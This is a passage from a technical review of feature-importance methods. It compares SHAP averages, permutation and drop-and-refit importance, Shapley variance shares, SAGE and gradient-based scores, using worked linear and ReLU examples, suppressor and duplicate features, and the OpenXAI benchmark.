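A drawback of shuffling is that the ranking then describes the model partly on inputs that may be impossible, such as a newborn who weighs 80 kilograms. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for removing features, and they offer this one to researchers who already use SHAP averages for that purpose.

This failure does not occur in a linear model. In the interventional version of SHAP, which the proof covers, a feature's score is β(x − μ), which is zero for every instance only if β = 0 or the feature never varies. Shuffling would not change the ranking either, because each column keeps the same values. In the running example, the mean absolute value of x1 is 8.0 before and after shuffling.

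### How certain the ranking is

A global ranking from a sample can differ from the ranking for the whole population. In the example model, the chance that x1 ranks above x3 is 37 per cent for a single instance, about 12 per cent for an average over 10 instances, and less than 1 per cent for an average over 50.

Features with closer scores need more data to rank reliably. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, computed mean absolute SHAP values for a model of bicycle rentals, using 1,000 separate samples of 50 instances. One ranking appeared in 69.4 per cent of the samples, and another, with the month and working-day features in different places, appeared in 29.1 per cent. A bar chart from any one sample would not show that the ranking varies between samples.

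The method gives each feature a confidence interval for its rank. It tests whether the average scores of each pair of features differ by more than chance would explain, and corrects for the number of tests. The best rank in a feature's interval depends on how many features score clearly higher, and the worst on how many score clearly lower. If the tests find no clear difference between two features, their intervals overlap.

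The intervals are conservative. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, they covered all the true ranks almost 100 per cent of the time, against a target of 90 per cent. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) criticises the correction for greatly reducing the method's power to detect real differences, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. By a rough calculation at the 5 per cent level, even with only the three features of the example model, 50 instances would separate x1 from x3 in only about 60 per cent of samples.

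These intervals treat the model as fixed. To learn which features matter in the real population, an analyst must also allow for errors in the model. Suppose an analyst fits a linear model to 100 instances, with errors that have a standard deviation of 20, and includes an independent normal feature that has no effect on the outcome. If the feature's standard deviation is 1, its fitted coefficient will typically be about 1.6 in absolute value instead of 0. Its mean absolute SHAP value will then be about 1.3 on average, not far below the true 1.6 for x2. This bias arises because taking absolute values prevents positive and negative errors from cancelling, and computing SHAP values for more instances with the same model would not remove it.

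Whitehouse and colleagues show that this kind of bias makes ordinary confidence intervals invalid unless the model's error shrinks unrealistically fast as the data grow. They add correction terms for errors in the model and in the estimated SHAP values, which gives valid intervals for the mean square in large samples. For the mean absolute value, they also replace the absolute value function, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth curve that approaches it as the sample grows.

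*φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different uncertainty, whether an important feature raises or lowers the output. The method selects the features with the largest mean absolute SHAP values and fits a linear regression to the model's predictions using only those features, after rescaling everything to a standard deviation of 1. The table lists each feature's SHAP score beside its regression coefficient and confidence interval. It also reports how well the regression reproduces the predictions and how stable the coefficients are when the instances are resampled.

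For a random forest that predicts house prices in California, the table includes these rows:

| Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.534 | 0.780 | 0.761 to 0.799 |
| Average occupancy | 0.194 | −0.028 | −0.122 to 0.066 |
| Latitude | 0.141 | −0.609 | −0.640 to −0.578 |

Average occupancy ranks second by SHAP, but its interval includes zero, so the table doesn't show whether its effect is positive or negative. A feature can have a large effect that is positive for some homes and negative for others, which a single coefficient cannot describe. Kim and colleagues also tested the intervals on simulated outcomes. The intervals contained the coefficient they were meant to estimate at least 97 per cent of the time on six of seven datasets, but only 75 per cent of the time on the California data.

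The intervals do not measure uncertainty in the SHAP ranking. Kim and colleagues state that the intervals do not account for the ranking and selection of features. In the example model, with all three features in the table, the regression would reproduce the linear model perfectly, so every interval would have zero width. This would be true even with only 10 instances, when x1 has about a 12 per cent chance of ranking above x3.

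## Ranking features by lost accuracy or explained variance

A mean absolute SHAP value measures how far a feature moves a model's predictions, but not whether it moves them closer to the truth. Four other measures are calculated directly over the whole population instead of from local scores. Permutation importance and drop-and-refit importance measure how much the error grows without a feature. Shares of explained variance divide the variance of the outputs or outcomes among the features, and SAGE divides the model's accuracy among them. In a linear model with independent features, all four rank the features by contribution spread, |β|σ. When features are correlated, the rankings can differ sharply.

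Suppose the true outcome is the example model's output plus a random error with a standard deviation of 20. The model's mean squared error is then 20² = 400.

### Permutation importance

1. Measure the model's error on data held back from training.
2. Shuffle one feature's values across the instances and leave the other columns alone.
3. Measure the error of the same model again. The rise is the feature's importance.
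4. Average over several shuffles, restore the column and move to the next feature.

For a linear model fitted by least squares, we can work out the result in advance. Let e be the model's error on one instance. Shuffling replaces the feature's value x with a value x* from another instance, so the error becomes e + β(x − x*). Its square has three parts:

e² + 2eβ(x − x*) + β²(x − x*)²

The first part is the original squared error. The second averages to zero, because least-squares errors are uncorrelated with the features. In the third, x and x* are independent and each has variance σ², so their squared difference averages 2σ². The error therefore rises by

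2β²σ²

This gives 200 for x1, 8 for x2 and 450 for x3. For example, shuffling x3 raises the mean squared error from 400 to 850. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) derives the same formula and takes its square root, which is √2 times the contribution spread. It also notes that removing a feature's term without refitting the model, instead of shuffling the feature, halves the increase in mean squared error but leaves the order unchanged.

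### Drop-and-refit importance

1. Train the model on all the features and measure its error on held-back data.
2. Remove one feature and train the same kind of model again.
3. Measure the new error. The rise is the feature's importance.

Unlike shuffling, refitting lets the other features take over some of the missing feature's work. To see how much, we can split the feature into a part that the others predict and a remainder that they don't. The refitted model recovers the predictable part by adjusting its other coefficients. It loses only β times the remainder, so the error rises by

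β²σ²(1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the feature's variance that the other features predict. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, give the equivalent formula, β² times the average squared remainder. In the example the features are independent, so R² is 0 and the scores are 100, 4 and 225, exactly half the permutation scores.

The same formula explains the t-statistic. When features are correlated, the earlier approximation |t| ≈ |β|σ · √n / s gains a factor of √(1 − R²), where s is the standard deviation of the model's errors and n is the number of instances. Squaring it gives

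t² ≈ β²σ²(1 − R²) · n/s²

T-statistics and refitting therefore rank the features in the same order on a given dataset. For a least-squares fit, the two orders match exactly when the analyst measures both errors on the training data. On held-back data, chance can change the order of features with close scores.

Bladen and colleagues reach the same link under the narrower assumption that all pairs of features are equally correlated. They conjecture a formula for how much of the dropped feature's coefficient each remaining feature absorbs. The conjecture can be proved, because the formula gives each remaining feature's coefficient in a regression that predicts the dropped feature. Their simulations also show a bias in small samples. With 20 instances and 12 features, their correction factor implies that refitting overstates the square root of the importance by about 58 per cent.

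### Shares of explained variance

The contributions in the example model have variances of 100, 4 and 225, which add up to the output's variance of 329. Their shares of the total are 30, 1 and 68 per cent.

Correlated features have no such simple split, because part of the variance belongs to them jointly. Shapley effects divide it by averaging over orders:

1. For every set of features, find how much the expected output varies when only those features are known.
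2. Reveal the features one at a time and credit each with the increase in that variance.
3. Average each feature's credit over all possible orders.

LMG, a regression measure named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, applies the same averaging to the outcome instead of the output. It fits a separate regression to every set of features and credits each feature with the rise in R² from adding it, where R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains. In the example, the full regression explains 329 of the outcome's 729 units of variance, or 45 per cent. LMG splits this into 13.7 percentage points for x1, 0.5 for x2 and 30.9 for x3, in the same proportions as before.

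Statisticians have arrived at this idea several times. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) credits Kruskal (1987) and Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001) with dividing R² in this way, and Owen and Prieur (2017) with extending Shapley values to the variance of a function. *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation* (Chang and Chen, 2025) calls the R² version general dominance and treats it as the benchmark for other measures of relative importance.

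The drawback is that every set of features needs its own regression. With p features that means 2^p − 1 regressions, which is 7 for the example model but more than a million for 20 features. Relative weights are a popular shortcut. The method replaces the features with uncorrelated versions that stay as close as possible to the originals and measures how much of the outcome's variance each version explains. It then divides that amount among the original features according to their squared correlations with the new version. The result equals general dominance for two features and approximates it for more. Some critics have called the method's theory flawed and advised against using it. Chang and Chen defend it as one of many valid approximations, and in their simulations its way of making the features uncorrelated consistently outperformed the common alternatives.

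### SAGE

SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, divides the model's improvement over a constant guess. Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced it in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020). The procedure works on any model and needs no refitting:

1. Pick an instance whose true outcome is known, and start from the average prediction.
2. Reveal the instance's features one at a time in a random order. At each step, average the model's output over plausible values of the features still hidden.
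3. Credit each feature with the fall in the error when it is revealed.
4. Average the credits over many instances and orders.

If the true outcome for the example instance was 103, the squared error starts at 13² = 169, because the average prediction is 90. Revealing x3 first moves the prediction to 102 and cuts the error by 168, and revealing x1 then cuts the remaining 1. If x1 comes first, it cuts the error by 25 and x3 then cuts it by 144. Averaged over the two orders, x1 is credited with 13 and x3 with 156, while x2 gets 0 because it equals its mean. Step 4 then averages such credits over the population.

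*iSAGE* (2023) explains that SAGE values add up to the improvement in loss over predicting the mean. In the example, predicting the mean gives an error of 729, and the model's error is 400. With independent features, SAGE splits the difference of 329 into 100, 4 and 225.

### What correlation changes

Now suppose x1 and x3 have a correlation of 0.9, while the coefficients and standard deviations stay the same.

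| Measure | Scores for x1, x2, x3 if independent | Scores if x1 and x3 are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 200, 8, 450 | 200, 8, 450 |
| Drop-and-refit | 100, 4, 225 | 19, 4, 43 |
| Shapley share of output variance | 30%, 1%, 68% | 48%, 1%, 52% |

Permutation importance doesn't change, because its formula contains only the feature's own coefficient and variance. Drop-and-refit importance falls by 81 per cent for x1 and x3, since the refitted model can now use the remaining feature to make up for most of the loss of the other. The Shapley shares of x1 and x3 move towards each other because each feature predicts most of the variation in the other.

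With a correlation of 0.99, the drop-and-refit scores would be 2.0 for x1, 4 for x2 and 4.5 for x3. x1, the feature with the largest coefficient, would rank last, even though permutation importance would still put it far above x2. Both rankings are right, but they have different uses. Permutation is suited to finding out what the existing model relies on, and refitting to deciding which measurement to stop collecting.

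Bladen and colleagues used simulated data with 3 to 12 equally important features to check whether the formulas for linear regression also hold for random forests. The forests broadly followed the formulas, though less closely than linear regression did. This was a favourable test because the true relationship was still linear.

### A feature that only removes noise

A feature can improve predictions without being correlated with the target. Stefan Haufe and colleagues made such features, called suppressors, a standard test case in 2014. In the simplest version, x1 is a signal plus noise, x2 is the noise alone and the target is the signal. The signal and the noise are independent, with a variance of 1 each. The fitted model is

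x1 − x2

which subtracts the noise and recovers the target exactly. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that reading the weights as importance would make the two features equal contributors, although x2 carries no signal.

The scores follow from the formulas, given that x1 has variance 2, x2 has variance 1, and each feature predicts half of the other's variance.

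| Measure | x1 | x2 | What the scores support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the target | 0.71 | 0 | x2 is useless as the only predictor |
| Permutation | 4 | 2 | The fitted model relies on both features |
| Drop-and-refit | 1 | 0.5 | Without x2, the best linear model leaves half the target's variance unexplained |
| Shapley share of R² | 75% | 25% | Averaged over both orders, adding x2 explains a quarter of the variance |

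The Shapley shares come from three regressions. x1 alone explains 50 per cent of the target's variance, x2 alone explains none, and the two together explain all of it. So x2 adds 0 points if it enters first and 50 if it enters second, and its Shapley share is the average, 25 points.

The permutation scores are larger than the target's variance of 1. After we shuffle x2, the model subtracts the wrong noise and does worse than a constant guess. A permutation score is therefore not a share of the model's accuracy, and the scores of different features need not add up to a meaningful total.

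SAGE gives x2 either 0.25 or 0, depending on how the analyst fills in the hidden features. If the fill-in takes account of the known feature, SAGE matches the Shapley shares. If it ignores the known feature, x2 scores 0 and x1 scores 1. Revealing x2 first changes the prediction from 0 to −x2, which is pure noise, and raises the error from 1 to 2. Revealing x2 second cuts the error from 1 to 0, so the two changes cancel. For any linear model fitted by least squares, this version of SAGE scores each feature as β times its covariance with the outcome. Any feature uncorrelated with the outcome therefore scores 0, however much the model uses it.

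### Whether the noise feature is important

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) defines a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the target, which rules out the suppressor. Wilming and colleagues calculated the scores that popular methods give in a similar two-feature problem with a yes/no target. Permutation importance, SHAP and several others gave the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the noise in the two features was correlated. Looking only at the top-ranked features would not solve the problem, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

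Their argument rests on how people understand the word "important". *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out that people often assume an explanation reveals relationships between inputs and outcomes, and argues that a feature should be called important only if there is a genuine dependency between it and the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model may use age to correct for that. A doctor who reads that age is important could wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease.

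One can call x2 important because predictions get worse without it. Refitting without x2 raises the error from 0 to 0.5, and no coefficient for x1 can prevent this. Chang and Chen (2025) make a related argument in *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings*, that choosing features by their correlation with the outcome can discard one that is valuable only in combination with others. In their simulations, relative importance measures such as general dominance ranked features more accurately than correlation did, especially when other features masked a useful feature's correlation with the outcome. Models built from the relative importance rankings were competitive with the lasso, a standard selection method, and often beat it when the data contained clusters of highly correlated features.

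The two sides agree on every number in the table but disagree about what "important" means. A hospital that dropped age from the disease model would make worse predictions, so age is important to the model. A researcher looking for risk factors should ignore it. Wilming and colleagues are right that readers are likely to misread an unlabelled importance chart, but requiring important features to correlate with the target would exclude age, which the hospital needs for its predictions. A label such as "error without this feature" would serve both the hospital and the researcher.

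### Two copies of the same feature

Duplicate features raise the opposite problem: the model uses both, but needs only one. Raskutti and colleagues give this example:

y = ½·x1 + ½·x2, where x2 always equals x1

Let x1 have a variance of 1. Permutation importance is 2 · ¼ · 1 = 0.5 for each feature, and the Shapley shares are 50 per cent each. Drop-and-refit importance is 0 for each, because the remaining copy can take a coefficient of 1 and make the same predictions. An analyst who removed both features because of these zero scores would lose all the explained variance.

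When two features are duplicates, their coefficients are arbitrary. The model 3·x1 − 2·x2 then makes the same predictions as x1 alone, but its permutation scores are 18 and 8. Permutation importance therefore depends on which of many equivalent formulas is used, while drop-and-refit importance and Shapley shares are the same for all of them.

In this case, Shapley values give both copies credit, which their supporters see as an argument for using them. Verdinelli and Wasserman object that if there are many copies, each gets such a small share that none looks important. They add that most of the smaller models in the Shapley average predict badly, so it is unclear why they should count. They also argue that a Shapley value has no clear meaning, whereas a drop-and-refit score is the rise in error. They conclude that Shapley values offer little beyond refitting and take much more computation.

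They suggest dropping correlated features as a group. Removing both copies raises the error by 1, the full variance of y, even though removing either copy alone does not raise it. An analyst can start with one feature, add its most correlated partner to the group, refit, and repeat until the score stops rising much.

Another weakness of ranking by Shapley shares is that the result depends partly on how many columns record the same thing. Kumar and colleagues show for local scores that adding a redundant feature can change the division of credit even though it adds no information. The same happens to the shares of R² in the noise example. With x1 and x2 alone, the noise gets 25 per cent. If an exact copy of x2 is added, each copy gets 8.3 per cent, so the noise's total share falls to 17 per cent and the share of x1 rises from 75 to 83 per cent.

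### Four meanings of irrelevance

Raskutti and colleagues sort these disagreements by what it means for a feature to be irrelevant. They distinguish functional, statistical, risk-based and causal irrelevance, and divide statistical irrelevance into two types. The table applies their definitions to the noise feature and to each of the two copies.

| Meaning | A feature is irrelevant if | Noise feature | Either copy |
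|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Changing it never changes the model's output | Relevant | Relevant |
| Statistical, marginal | It carries no information about the outcome on its own | Irrelevant | Relevant |
| Statistical, conditional | It adds no information once the other features are known | Relevant | Irrelevant |
| Risk-based | The best model of the chosen type predicts equally well without it | Relevant | Irrelevant |
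| Causal | Intervening to change it would not change the outcome | Irrelevant | Unknown from the data alone |

In a linear model, permutation importance tests functional irrelevance, because its value, 2β²σ², is zero only if the coefficient is zero or the feature never varies. Drop-and-refit importance tests risk-based irrelevance by definition. None of the measures tests causal irrelevance, but if an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random and the feature has no marginal association with the outcome, it also has no causal effect on the outcome.

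Shapley shares do not match any row exactly. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of a chain in which x1 influences x2, x2 influences x3, and only x3 influences the outcome directly. The first two features add nothing once x3 is known, but they help predict the outcome when it is not, and the Shapley average includes those cases. If every link adds independent noise with variance 1, and x1 also has variance 1, the shares of the explained variance are 11 per cent for x1, 28 per cent for x2 and 61 per cent for x3. Refitting gives 0, 0 and 1. Despite its Shapley share, x1 need not be measured for prediction if x3 is known, though someone who wants to change the outcome may care about x1 most, since it starts the chain.

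They also ran several methods on simulated data with ten different structures. On chains like this one, SAGE gave more credit than any other method to features that were irrelevant once the rest were known. On pairs of near-copies, refitting scored the useful features so low that random error made them hard to tell from features with no effect.

Risk-based irrelevance also depends on the type of model. Suppose x1 is spread evenly between −1 and 1, x2 is its square, and the outcome equals x2. Dropping x2 does not raise the error of a flexible model that can square x1, but it raises a linear model's error from 0 to 0.089, the full variance of the outcome. Anyone who reports a drop-and-refit score should therefore name the type of model.

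### Correlated features with a coefficient of zero

The method of filling in hidden features matters most when a feature the model does not use is correlated with one it does use. Interventional Shapley values are also called marginal, and observational Shapley values, which take account of the known features, are also called conditional.

Suppose the dataset for the example model contains a fourth feature, x4, with a coefficient of 0 and a correlation of 0.95 with x3. Permutation, refitting and marginal Shapley values all give x4 a score of zero. Shapley effects, which are conditional, give these shares:

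| Feature | Coefficient | Share without x4 in the analysis | Share with x4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 10 | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| x2 | 2 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| x3 | 3 | 68.4% | 37.5% |
| x4 | 0 | – | 30.9% |

A feature that the model never uses now ranks above the feature with the largest coefficient. Chen and colleagues describe a similar case with real data, where a model of mortality risk did not include body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave body mass index high importance because it was correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use.

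Whether this is a fault depends on the question being asked. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for understanding the model's formula, for example when debugging it, and conditional values for understanding what information its predictions depend on. If x4 recorded ethnicity, a protected characteristic, and x3 were a postcode that acted as a proxy for it, an auditor might want x4 to score highly. A score of zero would correctly show that the formula does not use x4, but it would hide how closely the predictions follow ethnicity.

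*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) is less favourable to the conditional approach. It argues that SAGE can credit features the model does not use, and can give so many features a non-zero score that the list of important ones becomes unmanageable. That is a serious problem for someone choosing features, but less so for the auditor, who has a particular feature in mind.

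Kumar and colleagues see a dilemma, because both versions have technical drawbacks. Conditional values require a model of how every subset of features predicts the rest, and the results depend on which features the analyst includes. Marginal values require predictions for combinations of features that may never occur.

### Costs and weaknesses

Permutation importance also tests the model on impossible combinations of feature values. Kumar and colleagues consider a dataset in which x3 is the product of x1 and x2. Almost every shuffled value of x3 breaks that rule, so the model must predict on inputs unlike any in its training data. The formula 2β²σ² still holds for a linear model, but a flexible model may behave erratically on such inputs, and the importance score then partly reflects behaviour that never affects a real prediction.

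One remedy is to replace each value with a random draw from the values that are plausible given the instance's other features. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) proves that under squared error, for a model that predicts the true average outcome, the resulting rise in error is twice the drop-and-refit importance. For the noise feature in the suppressor example, the error rises by 1, compared with 2 under ordinary permutation. This method avoids impossible inputs and refitting, but it requires a good model of how the features depend on one another.

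Refitting avoids impossible inputs but requires training one extra model for each feature. Shapley shares based on refitting take far more computation. Verdinelli and Wasserman cite a result that the number of sampled submodels must grow in proportion to the number of instances, which can mean thousands of refits. The scores can also be wrong because of flaws in the learning method. In one of their simulations, a random forest underestimated the importance of a feature with a true coefficient of 5, and the error grew as the features became more correlated. Fitting a linear regression first, and then fitting the forest to the residuals, largely solved the problem.

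All measures of lost accuracy depend on how the analyst measures error. Squared error gives most weight to large mistakes. If the model predicts perfectly before shuffling, the earlier rare yes/no feature, which has a coefficient of 50 and is "yes" in 1 per cent of instances, has a permutation importance of 49.5 under squared error, far above the 8 for x2. Its importance under mean absolute error is only 0.99, below the 2.26 for x2.

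Squared error can also miss a feature. If a feature affects only the spread of the outcome and not its average, dropping it leaves the squared error unchanged. A hospital that used the model to decide which patients need a wide safety margin would still need that feature, but could detect its importance only with a loss that scores the whole predicted range of outcomes.

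## Applying the ranking rules to neural networks

Contribution spread, |β|σ, requires one coefficient per feature, but a neural network's slope in a feature can differ between instances. Many networks use ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit's input changes sign, the network's output is a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant. A ReLU network therefore divides the input space into regions and acts as a separate linear model in each, so its slopes change only at the boundaries between regions.

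Adding a single ReLU to the example model shows what changes:

f(x) = 50 + 10·max(0, x1) + 2·x2 + 3·x3

The slope in x1 is 10 when x1 is positive and 0 when it is negative. The output is still 103 for the example instance, and it is 102 for an otherwise identical instance with x1 = −0.1.

| Score for x1 | x1 = 0.1 | x1 = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 10 | 0 |
| Gradient×input | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, mean baseline | 1 | 0 |
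| SHAP | −3.0 | −4.0 |

In the linear model, the last three scores would all be 1 for the first instance and −1 for the second. SHAP now differs because it compares x1's contribution with the average contribution, which is 4.0, rather than with the contribution at the average input, which is 0. x1 therefore gets a SHAP value of −4.0 at a point where the output is flat in x1. At x1 = 0.4, its SHAP value is almost zero, although the slope there is 10.

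The global rules also give different values once the model has a ReLU. In the linear model, x1 has a contribution spread of 10 however we calculate it. With the ReLU, the average slope times x1's standard deviation is 5, the root mean square slope times x1's standard deviation is 7.1, and the actual standard deviation of x1's contribution is 5.8. The last is the direct equivalent of contribution spread, and we can calculate it from the contribution at each instance, without a coefficient. It still ranks the features in the order x3, x1, x2.

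### Simulations with known contributions

With real data, nobody knows how much each feature contributed to an outcome, so Koenen and Wright simulated outcomes that were sums of separate effects, one per feature, and trained neural networks on them. They measured how well each method's scores correlated with the true effects. They tried effect sizes of 0.1, 0.4 and 1, and several common ways of scaling numeric features and encoding categories.

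Plain gradients attributed contributions poorly, as we should expect for a linear effect. The true contribution βx changes with every instance, while a network that has learned the effect perfectly has the same slope everywhere. Any variation in the slope comes from errors in the fit, and we have no reason to expect those errors to follow βx. Gradient×input multiplies the slope by x, so it follows the contribution closely.

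Weak effects are harder to recover from a network's scores than strong ones. Suppose the network's errors add random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a feature's scores, and the feature itself has a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the scores and the true effect would be 0.995 for an effect size of 1, 0.97 for 0.4 and only 0.71 for 0.1.

Each feature's scores can correlate highly with its contributions and still rank the features incorrectly. Adding a constant to a feature's scores, or multiplying them by a positive factor, does not change the correlation. In the example model, the scores of x2 correlate perfectly with its contributions whether the baseline is zero or the mean, even though the zero baseline gives 40 and the mean baseline gives 0.

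Input scaling affects slopes more than relevances. In the linear example, dividing each feature by its standard deviation before fitting makes the slopes equal to the contribution spreads, 10, 2 and 15, but leaves the mean-baseline relevances unchanged. Anyone who ranks features by a network's gradients should therefore report how the inputs were scaled.

### Finding the features that matter at all

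Koenen and Wright also tested whether the methods could separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. Each dataset had 20 features, 10 of which affected the outcome. For each of 1,000 test instances, they selected the 10 features with the largest absolute scores and calculated the F1 score. Since they selected as many features as were relevant, F1 is the fraction of the 10 relevant features that the method found, and guessing would give 0.5. They averaged the results over 500 repetitions.

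Plain gradients ranked features with linear effects almost perfectly. The gradient of a linear effect is constant, so it does not shrink when a feature's value is near zero. That helps with ranking, though it made gradients poor at attributing contributions.

The earlier formula for reversed rankings shows the size of the advantage. Suppose a relevant feature has a coefficient of 1, an irrelevant one has a coefficient of 0.05 by chance, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The irrelevant feature ranks higher in (2/π) · arctan(0.05), or about 3 per cent, of instances under gradient×input, but never under the slope. The table extends the calculation to ten relevant features with equal coefficients and ten irrelevant ones with coefficients of 0.05. The F1 scores are approximate and are not Koenen and Wright's results.

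| Coefficient of the relevant features | Chance that a given irrelevant feature outranks a given relevant one | F1, gradient×input | F1, slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.94 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 8% | 0.86 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 30% | 0.65 | 1 |

Averaging would remove this disadvantage. Over 1,000 instances, the mean absolute gradient×input score would be about 0.80 for a feature with a coefficient of 1, 0.08 for one with a coefficient of 0.1 and 0.04 for an irrelevant feature. All ten relevant features would rank above the irrelevant ones, even in the bottom row of the table. So the test shows a weakness of ranking features from single instances, not of using gradient×input in a global ranking.

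Koenen and Wright distinguish between whether a feature matters and which of two features matters more. The F1 score measures only the first, since it ignores the order within the top ten. In the original units of the example model, ranking by slope identifies all three features as relevant but puts x1 above x3 in every instance, although x3 has the larger contribution spread.

The success of plain gradients depends on conditions that real data may not meet:

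- **Similar spreads.** A feature that varies little can pick up a large coefficient by chance. With 100 instances and errors with a standard deviation of 20, an irrelevant feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 would have a coefficient of about 16 in absolute value on average, more than the 10 for x1.
- **Linear effects.** If a feature acts through its square, its slope is 2x and vanishes near zero, just as gradient×input does for a linear effect.
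- **No correlations.** Koenen and Wright's simulations did not include correlated features. If an irrelevant feature has a correlation of 0.95 with a relevant one, chance coefficients become 3.2 times as large, so 0.05 would become 0.16. That is more than the weakest true effect of 0.1.
- **No interactions.** The simulations left these out too. If the outcome is x1·x2, the slope in x1 equals x2, so x1 looks irrelevant whenever x2 is near zero.

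### Benchmarks that treat coefficients as the right answer

A linear model's coefficients are an obvious standard for comparing attribution methods. The public benchmark *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) uses them this way. For a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, it treats the coefficients as the ground-truth explanation of every prediction. It scores six methods on up to 1,000 test instances per dataset, partly by how well their rankings match the coefficients.

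The table shows the average rank correlation with the coefficients on four datasets, where 1 means an identical order. LIME fits a small linear model to the outputs at random points near the instance and returns that model's coefficients.

| Method | Home-equity credit | Income | Diabetes | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, as run | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
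| LIME | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SHAP | 0.29 | 0.32 | −0.05 | 0.21 |
| Gradient×input | 0.29 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.28 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.01 |

In a logistic regression, the derivative of the probability p with respect to a feature is the feature's coefficient times p(1 − p). At any given instance, p(1 − p) is the same for all features, so the plain gradient necessarily ranks them in the same order as their coefficients.

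The perfect score for Integrated Gradients is more surprising, because in a linear model the method normally gives β(x − x′), which equals gradient×input when the baseline x′ is zero. It scored perfectly because Agarwal and colleagues ran it with the option to multiply by the inputs switched off, so it returned only the average gradient along the path. The usual version would presumably have scored about as badly as gradient×input.

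In the example model, with its original units, the coefficients rank the features x1, x3, x2. Correct zero-baseline relevances for the example instance rank them in the opposite order, so their rank correlation with the coefficient ranking would be −1. For correct SHAP values, the correlation would be 0.5. Neither result would indicate an error in the method, since both sets of scores follow exactly from their definitions.

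Koenen and Wright likewise object to gradients as a ground truth because gradients measure sensitivity, not contributions. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, add that the benchmark has a single ideal explanation for all inputs. They consider methods that always return it undesirable in practice because such methods cannot explain individual predictions. Instead of reporting the official scores, they used the benchmark's models to check whether explanations change with the inputs.

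Rawal and colleagues propose their own method, which learns how much knowing a feature's value should change a guess about the model's output. In a linear model with independent features and squared error, that amount is β(x − μ), the same as the SHAP value. Their method would therefore also score badly against the coefficients, so they have an interest in the objection, but it is sound, at least for methods meant to explain contributions.

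Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always identify whether an output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients may not. Someone who wants to know how a slight change in an input would affect the output should prefer a method that does well on this benchmark.

The coefficients in *OpenXAI* are also more useful for global ranking than raw ones. Agarwal and colleagues rescale the features to run from 0 to 1, so a coefficient gives the effect of moving a feature across its whole range. The ranking then no longer depends on the features' units, but extreme values can still distort it.

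*OpenXAI* includes a second kind of test that needs no ground truth. It adds a little random noise to the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how much the predicted probability changes. On the credit data, the average change was 0.076 for the plain gradient, 0.045 for SHAP and 0.039 for random scores. The noise has the same size for every continuous feature, so in a linear model it moves the weighted sum in proportion to the coefficient, whatever the instance's own values. Ranking by coefficient therefore scores highest almost by definition, and the result is not independent support for gradients.

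The gap was smaller for neural networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU units each. On the heart disease data, the changes were 0.089 for the plain gradient, 0.079 for gradient×input, 0.073 for SHAP and 0.047 for random scores.

A linear model could still be a good benchmark if each method were scored against its own target: β for the gradient, βx for gradient×input and β(x − μ) for SHAP. A low score would then mean that the software had failed to compute that target correctly, for example because it used too few samples.

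For simulated data, the known effects may not accurately describe the trained model. Agarwal and colleagues consider an outcome that depends only on features A and B, which are correlated with C and D. An accurate model may rely on C and D instead, and an explanation that correctly reports this would look wrong. They avoid the problem by generating independent features in well-separated clusters, each with its own relevant features and weights, so the correct explanation is the same for every instance in a cluster.

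### Ranking features within a region

A ranking for each region is a natural compromise between one ranking for all instances and a separate one for each instance. In the ReLU version of the example model, the contribution spread of x1 is 5.8 across all instances, but 0 among those where x1 is negative and 6.0 among those where it is positive.

Salim Amoukou and Nicolas Brunel, who wrote *Regional Explanations*, argue that SHAP cannot recover such differences even when the features are independent and the calculation is exact. Their example has two regions, chosen by the sign of x6:

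- If x6 ≤ 0, the output is a1·x1 + a2·x2.
- If x6 > 0, the output is a3·x3 + a4·x4.

For an instance with a negative x6, the model uses only x1 and x2 in its formula. But x3 and x4 still get SHAP values, because SHAP also accounts for what the output would be if x6 were unknown.

We can work out the values when every coefficient is 1 and every feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1. If SHAP reveals x3 before x6, there is still a 50 per cent chance that x3 will count, so the expected output changes by 0.5·x3. If it reveals x6 first, x3 no longer matters and adds nothing. The average is 0.25·x3. The same reasoning gives 0.75·x1 for x1. Take the instance below:

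| Feature | Value | Slope | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.15 |
| x2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.30 |
| x3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 |
| x4 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.10 |
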